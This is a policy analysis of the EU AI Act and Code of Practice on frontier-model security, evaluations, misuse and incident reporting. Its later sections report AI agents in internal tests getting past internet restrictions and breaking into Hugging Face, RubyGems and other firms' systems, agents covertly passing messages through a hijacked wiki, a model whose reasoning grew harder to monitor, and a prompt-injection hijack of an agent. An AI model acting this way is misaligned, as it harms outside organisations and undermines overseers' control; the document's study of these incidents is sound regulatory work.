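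The company also chooses its evaluators, and the Code gives no government body a right to be among them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, mentions that Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and a few days later committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Both decisions seem compatible with the Code, as long as some qualified outsider tests the model.

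### Keeping the weights secure

Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it is defending against. These must at least include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and who have good attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. Insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models that might copy themselves out of the company's systems.

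The measures are mostly standard good practice applied strictly. A company has to keep a register of every place where it stores an unreleased model's weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit as appropriate, limit how many people can access them, and run background checks on those people. The company also isolates the model in a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted connections to other computers, to stop it from copying itself. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same result.

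The Code's list does not name foreign governments. It refers only to "other expected threat actors", so a company that expects a state to try to steal its model must itself add that threat to the goal. The description of non-state attackers, which dates from July 2025, may also understate what they can now do. It defines their resources in people, months and euros, and AI agents have since made it possible to do more with the same staff, time and money.

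The Code exempts a company from these security rules for any model that is less capable than some model anyone can download. This seems sound, since a thief would gain little, but the exemption covers more closed models as open-weight ones improve. The Code also doesn't specify how to compare a model that is better overall with one that is better at, say, virology.

### One model from training to release

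Suppose a company that has signed the Code and has no earlier systemic-risk models decides on 4 January 2027 to train one with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It starts training on 1 February and wants to release the model on 15 June. The table uses the latest dates the rules allow, or plausible ones where the rules leave the timing open, and ignores public holidays.

| Date in 2027 | What the company does | What exists on paper | Who outside the company has seen it |
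|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January | Notifies the Commission that the model will exceed the compute threshold | The notification | The Commission |
| 15 February | Approves its framework, four weeks after the notification | The framework | The AI Office, by 22 February, without redactions |
| February to April | Trains the model and runs quick tests at points it has chosen | Internal test results | Nobody, unless the AI Office asks |
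| 3 to 28 May | Carries out the full evaluation | Full test results and a draft model report | External evaluators, who know their own results |
| Early June | Decides that the risks are acceptable | The reasons for going ahead, in the model report | Possibly nobody |
| 15 June | Releases the model | The finished model report | The AI Office, on the same day or up to three weeks later |

The deadline for the framework is counted from the notification, not from the start of training, so a provider can begin training two weeks before it must have the framework.

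The last document, the Safety and Security Model Report, is the key one. It explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and describes the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It contains all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation so that the AI Office can judge for itself. It compares the risks with and without safeguards. It also includes any available reports from external evaluators and outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

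The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can take another 15 business days, until 6 July in this example, but it must send an interim version without delay. The interim version must give the reasons for releasing the model but need not include the full test results. Customers could therefore be using the model for three weeks before the Office sees most of the evidence.

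This timetable does not require anyone outside the company to approve anything. The company decides whether the risks are acceptable, and the AI Office learns of the decision at the same time as the public or shortly before.

The Code is more specific about who inside the company does what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, is mainly about this part because it most needs clarification. It distinguishes four roles. A committee of the board typically handles oversight. The executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, own it. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, provides support and monitoring, and must not also run research or product development. An internal audit team or similar body provides assurance, which means checking for the board that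 the whole arrangement works.

The Code does not specify which of these people has the final say on a release, and the model report only has to describe how the company made the decision. The executive who most wants to launch the model could therefore be the one who signs off on its risks, while the risk officer only advises.

The public may see very little of this. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove anything that is commercially sensitive or would weaken their safeguards.

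### After release

Once the model is on the market, the company must monitor how people use it and what it turns out to be capable of. The *Code of Practice* suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report flaws, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. If the company runs its own product on the model, it must monitor the model there too.

The provider must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not take legal action against them for their findings if they follow some basic rules, and it normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. This is perhaps the part of the chapter that most helps outsiders contradict the company, but the access comes only after release, and the company sets the criteria for who gets it.

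The company has to update the model report whenever something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. That could be a serious incident, a near miss, a new tool that makes the model more capable, or a better test that shows the old one missed something. If a change the company makes to the model would undermine that case, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

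Much of this works less well for open-weight models. A company can stop offering its weights for download, but it cannot take back the copies that people already have or see what they do with them. The Code deals with this mainly in advance, by requiring safeguards that suit how the company plans to distribute the model.

### Who sets the standard

The main criticism of these arrangements is that each company sets its own pass mark and reports its own result. Martino Lena illustrates the problem with the system card for GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI describes the model's tests and risks. When OpenAI tested Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that a model that declines a dangerous task could have done it. This is cautious, since it tends to overstate what the model can do. But another company might count refusals as failures, which would make its model look safer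 on the same test.

The second example is more troubling. According to the same system card, Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and the monitoring was less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. Better science would not settle whether that was the right decision, because people can agree on the measurements and still disagree about how much risk to take. Martino Lena accepts that such choices may be defensible, but objects that companies can present them as technical findings, and that the Code requires companies to justify their criteria but leaves them a lot of room to decide what justification is good enough.

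GovAI reaches a similar conclusion about biological risks. It finds that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and document these risks, and that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that companies' results are difficult to compare. A regulator therefore has trouble telling whether a model got better results because it is safer or because its test was easier.

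The AI Office can challenge providers, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models were asked additional questions about Article 55. It is unclear whether the office has enough staff to check the answers. The chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 in July 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

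The usual defence of the Code is that fixed standards would be out of date within months. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already reflects this concern, referring to a balance between specific commitments and "the flexibility to update rapidly". This is probably why the final version often refers to the state of the art and rarely to a particular test. The Code's chairs recommended updating it about every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases, but the leading companies replace their models much faster. A model could easily have passed a test from 2025 and still been dangerous in ways nobody had thought to test for. Even Martino Lena concedes that fixed safety standards may be the wrong target, and would prefer the AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which companies have to make and explain judgements.

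I find this defence convincing for tests and less so for limits.

The EU could in principle set a ceiling on risk, for instance on how much more likely a model may make a mass-casualty attack, and let companies choose how to measure it. Tests go out of date as models improve, but a ceiling need not change if it is based on how much harm society is willing to accept. However, nobody can yet estimate the probability of such an attack with much confidence. Companies would still have to produce the estimate, so much of the discretion they now have in setting limits might move to how they calculate the risk. GovAI more modestly suggests that companies report biological uplift in a standard format and tie each capability threshold to a specific response. Companies would still set their own limits, but the AI Office could at least see which company had set the loosest ones.

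## How far these duties cover deliberate misuse

The AI Act contains very little about people who deliberately use a model to cause harm. It regulates companies and leaves those people to criminal law. Most of what the EU expects companies to do about misuse is in the Code of Practice. The Code covers fairly thoroughly how a model could contribute to a weapon or a cyberattack, but it is weaker on catching people who use one that way.

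### Defining catastrophic misuse

Misuse is catastrophic if a person means to cause harm, an AI model contributes materially, and the result is mass casualties or comparable damage to society. A bombing would not count if the bomber only used a chatbot to translate an email, because the model's contribution would not be material.

Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how many casualties would be enough, but California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, does. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The figure of 50 is a political choice. An earlier version of the bill set it at 100, according to a committee analysis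 from the California State Assembly.

Under SB 53, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Because of that last condition, an attack that shuts down a power grid seems to fall outside the definition if a gang directs the model step by step, however many people die. The same attack could qualify if the gang starts the model and leaves it to work alone. The law also disregards information that people can find in much the same form without an AI model.

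California's numbers are a reasonable rough minimum for catastrophic misuse, but its treatment of cyberattacks is too narrow because a person usually directs the attack.

The Act defines "systemic risk" much more loosely. The definition gives no casualty figure, lists no weapons or crimes, and doesn't require the harm to come from one incident. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds the uncertainty about these models into the law instead of resolving it, by creating a flexible category with unclear limits. That flexibility could be useful after an attack of a kind nobody had predicted, but it gives companies less guidance beforehand.

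The definition also fits terrorism a little awkwardly. A systemic risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", but one person who uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen spreads nothing through the value chain. The best answer is probably that the dangerous capability spreads, because it goes into every product that companies build on the model. The European Commission counts such cases, since it lists lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons as an example of systemic risk. In theCiode's Safety and Security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) also tell companies to consider whether a risk has "asymmetric impact", meaning that a few people could cause disproportionate harm.

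### Three borderline cases

Suppose criminals use a model to cheat 200,000 people out of $6,000 each. The total of $1.2 billion is above California's figure, but 200,000 thefts are hardly a single incident, and it would be more natural to call them a crime wave than a catastrophe. The scheme fits the EU's idea of systemic risk better because it reaches so many people. Fraud is not among the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess, but *Regulating AI Agents* treats large-scale scams as covered by those four, presumably as a form of harmful manipulation.

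In another case, a gang uses a model to break into one hospital's network and lock its records. Ambulances have to go elsewhere, and three patients die. The misuse is serious but well short of catastrophic, and California's law would not treat it as a catastrophe. The Code's cyber risk concerns "large-scale sophisticated" attacks, so an attack on one hospital might not qualify by itself. But a model that made this attack easy would probably make many similar attacks easy too, and the provider has to assess that possibility. The provider would also have to report the deaths to the AI Office as a serious incident.

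In the third case, a man uses a model to plan a biological attack, but police arrest him before he has made anything. Nobody is hurt, so catastrophic misuse has not occurred, and California's reporting duty probably does not apply because it depends mostly on actual harm. Under the Code, this is a "near miss", a serious incident that could have happened but did not. The company must take it into account when it identifies risks, and must update its model report if the plot seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. However, the Code's fixed reporting deadlines apply only to serious incidents. The company has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report, and then five business days to share the approved version with the AI Office. The Office could easily learn of the plot from the news first. This is a weakness because a failed biological plot may be much better evidence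 of a catastrophic risk than a successful attack on one hospital.

### A test of the Act against nine kinds of malicious use

*Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, is the most systematic attempt to check the Act's coverage. It takes the malicious uses that AI safety organisations, policy reports, academics and incident records mention most, groups them into nine kinds, and looks for provisions in the Act that address each kind. It finds that the Act covers one kind extensively and four partially, and does not directly cover the other four.

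| Malicious use | Coverage in the Act | What the analysis found |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | No direct coverage | Only the general duties on systemic-risk models |
| AI systems that someone builds to be destructive | No direct coverage | The same general duties, plus human oversight of high-risk systems |
| Autonomous weapons and military use | No direct coverage | Outside the Act, except for systems that also have civilian uses |
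| Concentration of power | No direct coverage | Some limits on the state, none on corporations |
| Disinformation and persuasion | Partial | A ban on manipulative techniques and labels for synthetic content, but little to stop a chatbot from tailoring its persuasion to one person |
| Fake and abusive content | Partial | A ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and labels for deepfakes |
| Fraud and scams | Partial | Disclosure rules that may make impersonation less effective |
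| Cyberattacks | Partial | Rules that mostly protect AI systems from attack, not other targets from AI |
| State surveillance and oppression | Extensive | Bans on social scoring, predictive policing and some biometric identification |

The entry on abusive content is partly out of date, because the analysis appeared before the EU banned "nudification" tools and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The second row can also be confusing, because a person who releases an AI agent with instructions to do damage is misusing it, even if nobody can control the agent afterwards.

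These ratings are judgements about the Act's wording, not measures of whether any rule works in practice, and the tally gives a biological attack the same weight as a phishing campaign. Elcano also assesses whether the Act would make a good model for other countries, which might copy it without the rest of EU law, rather than whether Europeans are protected. By that standard, it is a flaw if the Act relies on another European law to fill a gap, though it may not matter much to someone living in the EU which law fills it.

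### Why the Act leaves so much out

The Elcano Royal Institute concludes that most of these gaps are deliberate. Making a biological weapon, defrauding people and breaking into computers were crimes before AI, and legislators saw little reason to ban them again. The AI Act was meant to add safeguards that make these crimes harder to commit with AI. Other EU laws cover some of the remaining gaps. For example, the Digital Services Act deals with some online persuasion, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products.

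The Act also excludes personal, non-professional use of AI systems. A man who asks a chatbot for help with poisoning his neighbours has no duties under the Act, though he is committing a crime. Elcano accepts that regulators could check what individuals do at home only through large-scale surveillance. The law therefore depends on companies to limit misuse in advance and on the police to deal with the rest. Elcano objects that AI makes such crimes easier and more tempting, so the threat of prosecution deters fewer people. This objection is strongest for catastrophic misuse. Prosecuting a fraudster may recover some money, but a trial cannot undo a mass poisoning, and an attacker who is prepared to die may not fear prosecution.

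Elcano's third concern is the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside a system's intended purpose that could still be expected from human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must plan for such misuse, but companies can disagree about what they should have expected. OpenAI, for example, argued in court that it was not responsible for the use of ChatGPT for self-harm because this use was "unforeseeable" and "improper".

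Elcano also applies this criticism to systemic-risk models, where it is less convincing. The definition concerns AI systems, each with an intended purpose. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to deal with systemic risks from "the use" of the model, and makes no exception for uses they did not intend. Foreseeability still matters, because the definition of systemic risk refers to "reasonably foreseeable negative effects". But a company that has tested its model for help with biological weapons could hardly claim that this misuse was unforeseeable.

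### What the Code adds on weapons and cyberattacks

Elcano is right that the Act's articles never single out biological weapons, but it leaves out the Code, whose four specified risks include both these weapons and cyberattacks. Its finding therefore makes the rules as a whole look weaker than they are. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures against it.

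For weapons, the Code covers every step from design and acquisition to release and use. A company has to consider how many people might want to misuse its model, how capable they are and what motivates them. Its safeguards must withstand jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and further training intended to remove the safeguards. The company has to test whether they do when its case for release depends on them. Some of the knowledge needed to test for weapons risks is classified, so the Code allows substitute tests that do not reveal it.

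A company can filter a model's inputs and outputs, train it to refuse certain requests, or at first offer it only to vetted customers. Each of these measures can get in the way of legitimate work. For example, a filter that blocked every question about viruses would stop some would-be terrorists but also many vaccine researchers. Samwald and colleagues recognise this problem and encourage companies to develop more precise methods, which they admit take more technical effort.

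The conflict is even sharper in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says AI is helping developers find and fix flaws faster than ever. A model that refused all such work would not protect anyone from an attacker using a different model.

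If Elcano had included the Code, it would probably have raised its rating for biological weapons to partial coverage. Cyberattacks would have kept their partial rating, with a stronger case for it. "Extensive" would be too generous for either, because the Code is voluntary and covers only systemic-risk models, which leaves out specialised biology models such as ESM3.

Elcano's own remedy is to use the Act's periodic reviews to fill gaps, in particular by adding to the list of high-risk uses, but this would do little about these two risks. It could work for persuasive chatbots, which companies sell openly. But nobody markets a product for making nerve agents, so a list of declared uses would not cover one. The duties on the underlying model are a much better way to deal with weapons.

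### When misuse unfolds over weeks

An AI agent can work towards a goal for a long time, using other software. *Regulating AI Agents* distinguishes two ways to misuse one. An attacker can run their own agent. A group probably backed by the Chinese state did this when it used agents based on Anthropic's Claude for espionage. An attacker can also hijack someone else's agent. In one case, instructions hidden in a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's login details and code.

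The paper argues that the EU's rules are poorly suited to both. People who misuse models try to avoid detection, and they can divide a harmful project into tasks that each look harmless. Most safeguards work best against a single, plainly dangerous request, which the model can refuse. They are much less effective when the harm comes from a long series of ordinary steps, or from several agents working together. The paper's example is a hijacked agent that gives people advice on money or health. Each conversation might look helpful to a reviewer, but over several months the agent could steer a person towards bad decisions by choosing what to emphasise and when.

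From this the paper concludes that outside evaluations, which take place only at set intervals, are poorly suited to detecting such misuse. This is true, though evaluation was never likely to detect it, because testing a model before release can show that it is capable of a long cyberattack but not that a particular customer has started one.

The Code partly covers the second task, since signatories must assess risks "continuously" throughout a model's life. Samwald and colleagues suggest several ways to monitor a model after release, including privacy-protecting analysis of what people ask it and what it answers, and following up breaches of the company's terms of use. A company that did this well could notice a suspicious pattern across several weeks of activity on one account. The claim that the rules rely on periodic checks is therefore too strong.

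A narrower version of the paper's concern still holds. The Code lists these methods as examples, and a company only has to "take into account" the list. The monitoring is meant to check whether the model's risks are still acceptable, which is somewhat different from stopping an attack in progress. An attacker could also plan with one company's model, write code with another's and run the operation on a third that they had downloaded. None of the three developers would see the whole project, and the developer of the downloaded model would normally see nothing.

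Businesses that deploy agents are closer to how the agents are used, but the Act requires less of them. Those using high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system's operation, but they have no general duty to anticipate how someone might hijack it. *Regulating AI Agents* considers it more promising to restrict who can use the most capable models and widen access gradually as evidence of safe use builds up. This could prevent many attackers from using the models, but it offers little control over anyone who already has access.

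### How close severe misuse is

The best recent evidence concerns cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers were using agent software that security professionals had built to test their clients' defences. According to Faisal (2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*), some of the attacks caused downtime, and others gave intruders a foothold in a network that they could use to continue the attack.

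The NCSC also stressed that the attacks were ordinary. None of the weaknesses was new, and the tools gave attackers no new abilities. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the agency thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. AI has made these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which mostly hurts organisations that had neglected basic precautions.

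The most worrying detail for the EU's rules is where the attackers get their models. The NCSC mentions "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", meaning people who sell access to closed models without permission. Developers have the least control over these two channels. Even with a closed model, the developer may see only the reseller's account, not the person behind it. Some leading developers of open-weight models have also not signed the Code. Stricter testing before release would do little about either channel unless it led companies to withhold weights or check their customers more carefully.

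Attackers may turn to more serious targets next. In its November announcement *Cyber chief*, the NCSC warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years. Such an attack could still do far less harm than a blackout that kills people, and nothing the NCSC has reported this autumn comes close to California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Attacks seem more likely to reach the $1 billion threshold first, since an attack on one widely used piece of software can disrupt thousands of businesses without injuring anyone.

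Biological misuse is much harder to judge. There is no known case of a mass-casualty biological attack with an AI model's help. Elcano names real tools sold for fraud, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, but for biological weapons it describes only possible misuse. The public evidence is mostly companies' own tests and experts' ratings, and, as with ESM3, specialists disagree about how much the models add to the danger.

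The lack of biological attacks is only mildly reassuring. Very few people ever attempt one, so the danger could grow considerably without producing a trend that a regulator could see. By contrast, criminals attempt so many cyberattacks that an agency can notice a rise within weeks.

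## Incidents in testing: whether the Act applies and what must be reported

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased OpenAI model during an internal test of hacking ability. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI had limited the models' internet access for safety, but they got past the limits and went to Hugging Face for help with the test.

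Other developers soon disclosed incidents too. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes them. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a similar test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

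These were failures of control. Nobody at the three companies set out to attack anyone, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. But the incidents raised a legal question that applies equally to misuse: whether the Act's duties begin only when a model goes on the market. If they do, OpenAI had no duty under the Act to protect the weights of its unreleased model during that test. If a criminal group or an employee had stolen the weights and used them to attack hospitals, OpenAI would have had no duty under the Act to report the theft to the AI Office, regardless of the thief's intentions or the number of victims.

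### The argument that duties begin at release

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around ideas such as placing a product on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing.

The Act's text gives this view considerable support. Article 55 imposes its duties on providers, and under Article 3(3) a company becomes a provider by developing a model and placing it on the market. A company that has released nothing is therefore not yet a provider. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the model is placed on the market or put into service.

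Küsters relies mainly on Article 2(8) in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep. He concludes that the break-in "likely falls outside" the Act's reporting rules because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. He calls the gap structural, since companies run their most demanding tests of dangerous capabilities before release. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

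Some of these provisions are stronger than others. The exclusion in Article 3(63) depends on how a company uses the model, so it fits a model under test much better than one that does everyday work for the company's staff. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for a planned trial of an AI system outside the laboratory, not for a model's escape onto the internet. A court might still decide that an exemption meant to leave researchers alone stops protecting them once their test reaches someone else's servers, although the wording contains no such limit.

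The definition of a provider is a bigger obstacle, because anyone who argues that the Act covers an unreleased model has to explain how its developer placed it on the market.

### The argument that duties begin with training

The European Commission told Tech Policy Press that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns general abilities from a very large amount of data. A Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" when asked in September whether it needed new safeguards.

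The European Commission had taken much the same position in its 2025 guidelines, which base it on two recitals. Recital 114 expects providers to take measures "along the entire model's lifecycle", and Recital 115 says something similar about cybersecurity. Recitals are not binding, so the Commission's case would be weak if it rested on them alone.

Two binding provisions also suggest that the Act covers models before they go on sale. The duty in Article 52 to notify the Commission of a large model can apply before training has started, and Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use.

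However, both also make sense if legislators were thinking only of companies that intend to release a model. Perhaps most of the text fits a reading in which a company becomes a provider by releasing a model, and must then account for everything it did with that model since training began. On this reading, a company has to assess risks early because it will need the results at release. But it would never have to account for a model it didn't release, and the Commission's statement contains no such exception.

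The European Commission treats everything from one large pre-training run as the same model, which could matter a great deal here. If OpenAI built its unreleased model from the same run as a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission could say that the model was on the market all along. If the unreleased model came from a new run, it was a new model, and the dispute over whether the Act applies remains. Outsiders usually cannot tell which is true, and a company may have a strong interest in how it describes the connection between the two models.

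### Models that stay in-house

OpenAI said in its technical report on the break-in that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover a model that its developer never releases. Andrš is particularly concerned with AI systems that help build their own successors, since a company would often do that work with models it keeps in-house.

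The European Commission's guidelines could bring such models under the Act. Their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This comes from Recital 97, which exempts a company from the duties if it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to such a product or service and don't affect anyone's rights. The Commission in effect treats any internal use outside this exemption as placing the model on the market.

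That inference is natural but not certain. Article 3(10) still defines making a model available as a "supply" in the course of a commercial activity, and a company does not ordinarily supply things to itself. The Court of Justice might prefer the plain meaning of "supply".

How the Act applies to a model depends heavily on what the model is for, as three imaginary companies illustrate. Each has trained a model above the compute threshold and released nothing from that training run.

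If a company trains a model only to study how models deceive the people testing them, and plans to delete it afterwards, the model is almost certainly outside the Act. It is hard to identify a provider, and Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. The model would lose this exemption if the company also used it to write training data for its next commercial product, although that would not change how useful the model is to a thief.

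Another company gives its model to its own programmers, who use it to write and repair the software behind a public chatbot. They are not testing the model, so the exclusions for research and testing fit poorly. The Commission would ask whether the model is essential to the chatbot. The company could reply that its programmers would manage with an older model, but Andrš notes that AI companies have said AI is heavily involved in their research and development, which somewhat weakens this reply. It may also matter where the programmers work. The Act treats a system as put into service if its maker starts using it "in the Union", and programmers in Dublin meet that condition more easily than programmers in San Francisco. There is a decent chance that the Act covers this model, though no court has ruled on the point.

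The last company has finished its model and is testing it for a launch in six weeks. It has notified the Commission and, if it has signed the Code, written its safety framework. If the model breaks into a bank's computer systems during the tests, the Commission would expect a report, but Küsters would say that the Act does not yet require one. If the company launches anyway, it will have to show that it assessed the risks properly beforehand. Its case that the risks are acceptable must cover the break-in, so the AI Office will read about it there. If the company instead cancels the launch because of the break-in, then on Küsters' reading it never has to tell the AI Office about it. The worst incidents are the most likely to lead to a cancelled launch, so this reading could hide the cases that a regulator most needs to know about.

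The guidelines' mention of people's rights could support another argument, though a court would probably find it strained. If a model under test broke into a company and exposed Europeans' personal data, the Commission could say that the test had affected their rights and therefore counted as placing the model on the market. The developer would then unintentionally become a provider when its safeguards failed.

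The Commission's reading of the current law seems strongest for a model headed for release, arguable for one that staff use every day, and weak for a pure research model. Only the Court of Justice can settle the matter. The Commission may first have to test its reading on a real company. It was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents in November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

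### What counts as a serious incident

Even when the Act plainly covers a model, its provider must report only "serious incidents". Article 3(49), quoted in DLA Piper (2025), defines one as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper says many of these terms are vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised them for it.

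The Code of Practice adds hacking, which is not on this list, as a separate category called serious cybersecurity breaches. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, this category includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights.

| Kind of harm | In the Act's definition? | Code's deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
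| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No | 5 days |
| Death | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health | Yes | 15 days |
| Infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Yes | 15 days |

The deadlines bind only companies that have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Others must report "without undue delay", and for them the deadlines are at most a guide to what the AI Office will expect.

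Surprisingly, a company would have ten days to report a biological attack that killed thousands of people, under the deadline for deaths, but only five to report stolen weights. Presumably the drafters gave less time where a quick warning could help others to limit the damage, but one would help at least as much in an epidemic. Ten days is a maximum, and a company that took all ten after such an attack would have trouble arguing that it had reported without undue delay.

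The missing category matters more for a company that has not signed the chapter, such as Meta. If its model broke into another firm without doing lasting damage, the Act would require a report only if the break-in fitted one of the four kinds of harm. Theft of personal data might qualify, since data protection law protects a fundamental right. If the model took only technical files, it is hard to see which category would apply.

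Companies may also worry that a report will be used against them. The Commission has tried to reassure them that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for these reports, with fields that follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

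### Why the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

Their conclusion about Hugging Face is fairly easy to defend, because one of the two models had already been released. Shortly after the break-in, the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe and that OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. Article 2(8) exempts only tests done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI has also signed the Code in full, and an AI agent breaking into another company's servers looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. Küsters' analysis discusses only the unreleased model, so his argument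 fails for this incident as a whole, though it could still hold for one that involved no released model.

This is one way a very similar incident could go unreported. If OpenAI had tested only its unreleased model, the same agents could have done the same damage to the same company, but whether OpenAI had to report it would have depended on the unsettled question of when duties begin. Developers have good reason to test their newest models separately, so this could plausibly happen.

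An incident could also fall outside the definition because it caused no identifiable harm. In another case that came to light in September, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Nothing was stolen, and no measurable harm was found. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that unintended behaviour with no concrete consequences has "no obvious reporting clock".

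It isn't clear whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. The Next Web writes that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that a report had arrived but would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says OpenAI did not report it. Both accounts seem to be based on the same Commission warning that incident reports are not a "tick-box" exercise, so one outlet may have misunderstood which incident the Commission was discussing.

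California has its own reporting law, but officials there said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The EU rules therefore covered an incident that California's did not. However, they do not require an independent investigation, so most of what the AI Office learns comes from the company whose model caused the incident.

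### The RubyGems incident

RubyGems is a public registry from which programmers download packages of code written in the Ruby language. *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the registry stopped accepting new accounts for four days from 12 May 2026 and removed more than 500 malicious files. Four months later, independent security researchers traced the incident to agents that OpenAI was testing.

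The researchers and OpenAI disagree about what the agents were doing. The researchers say the agents flooded the registry with 2,000 packages and tried to steal API keys, the credentials that let one program use another (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the agents used the registry to reach the internet, where they carried out harmless tasks and gathered public information. It told the press it could not confirm the claim that they tried to exploit security flaws.

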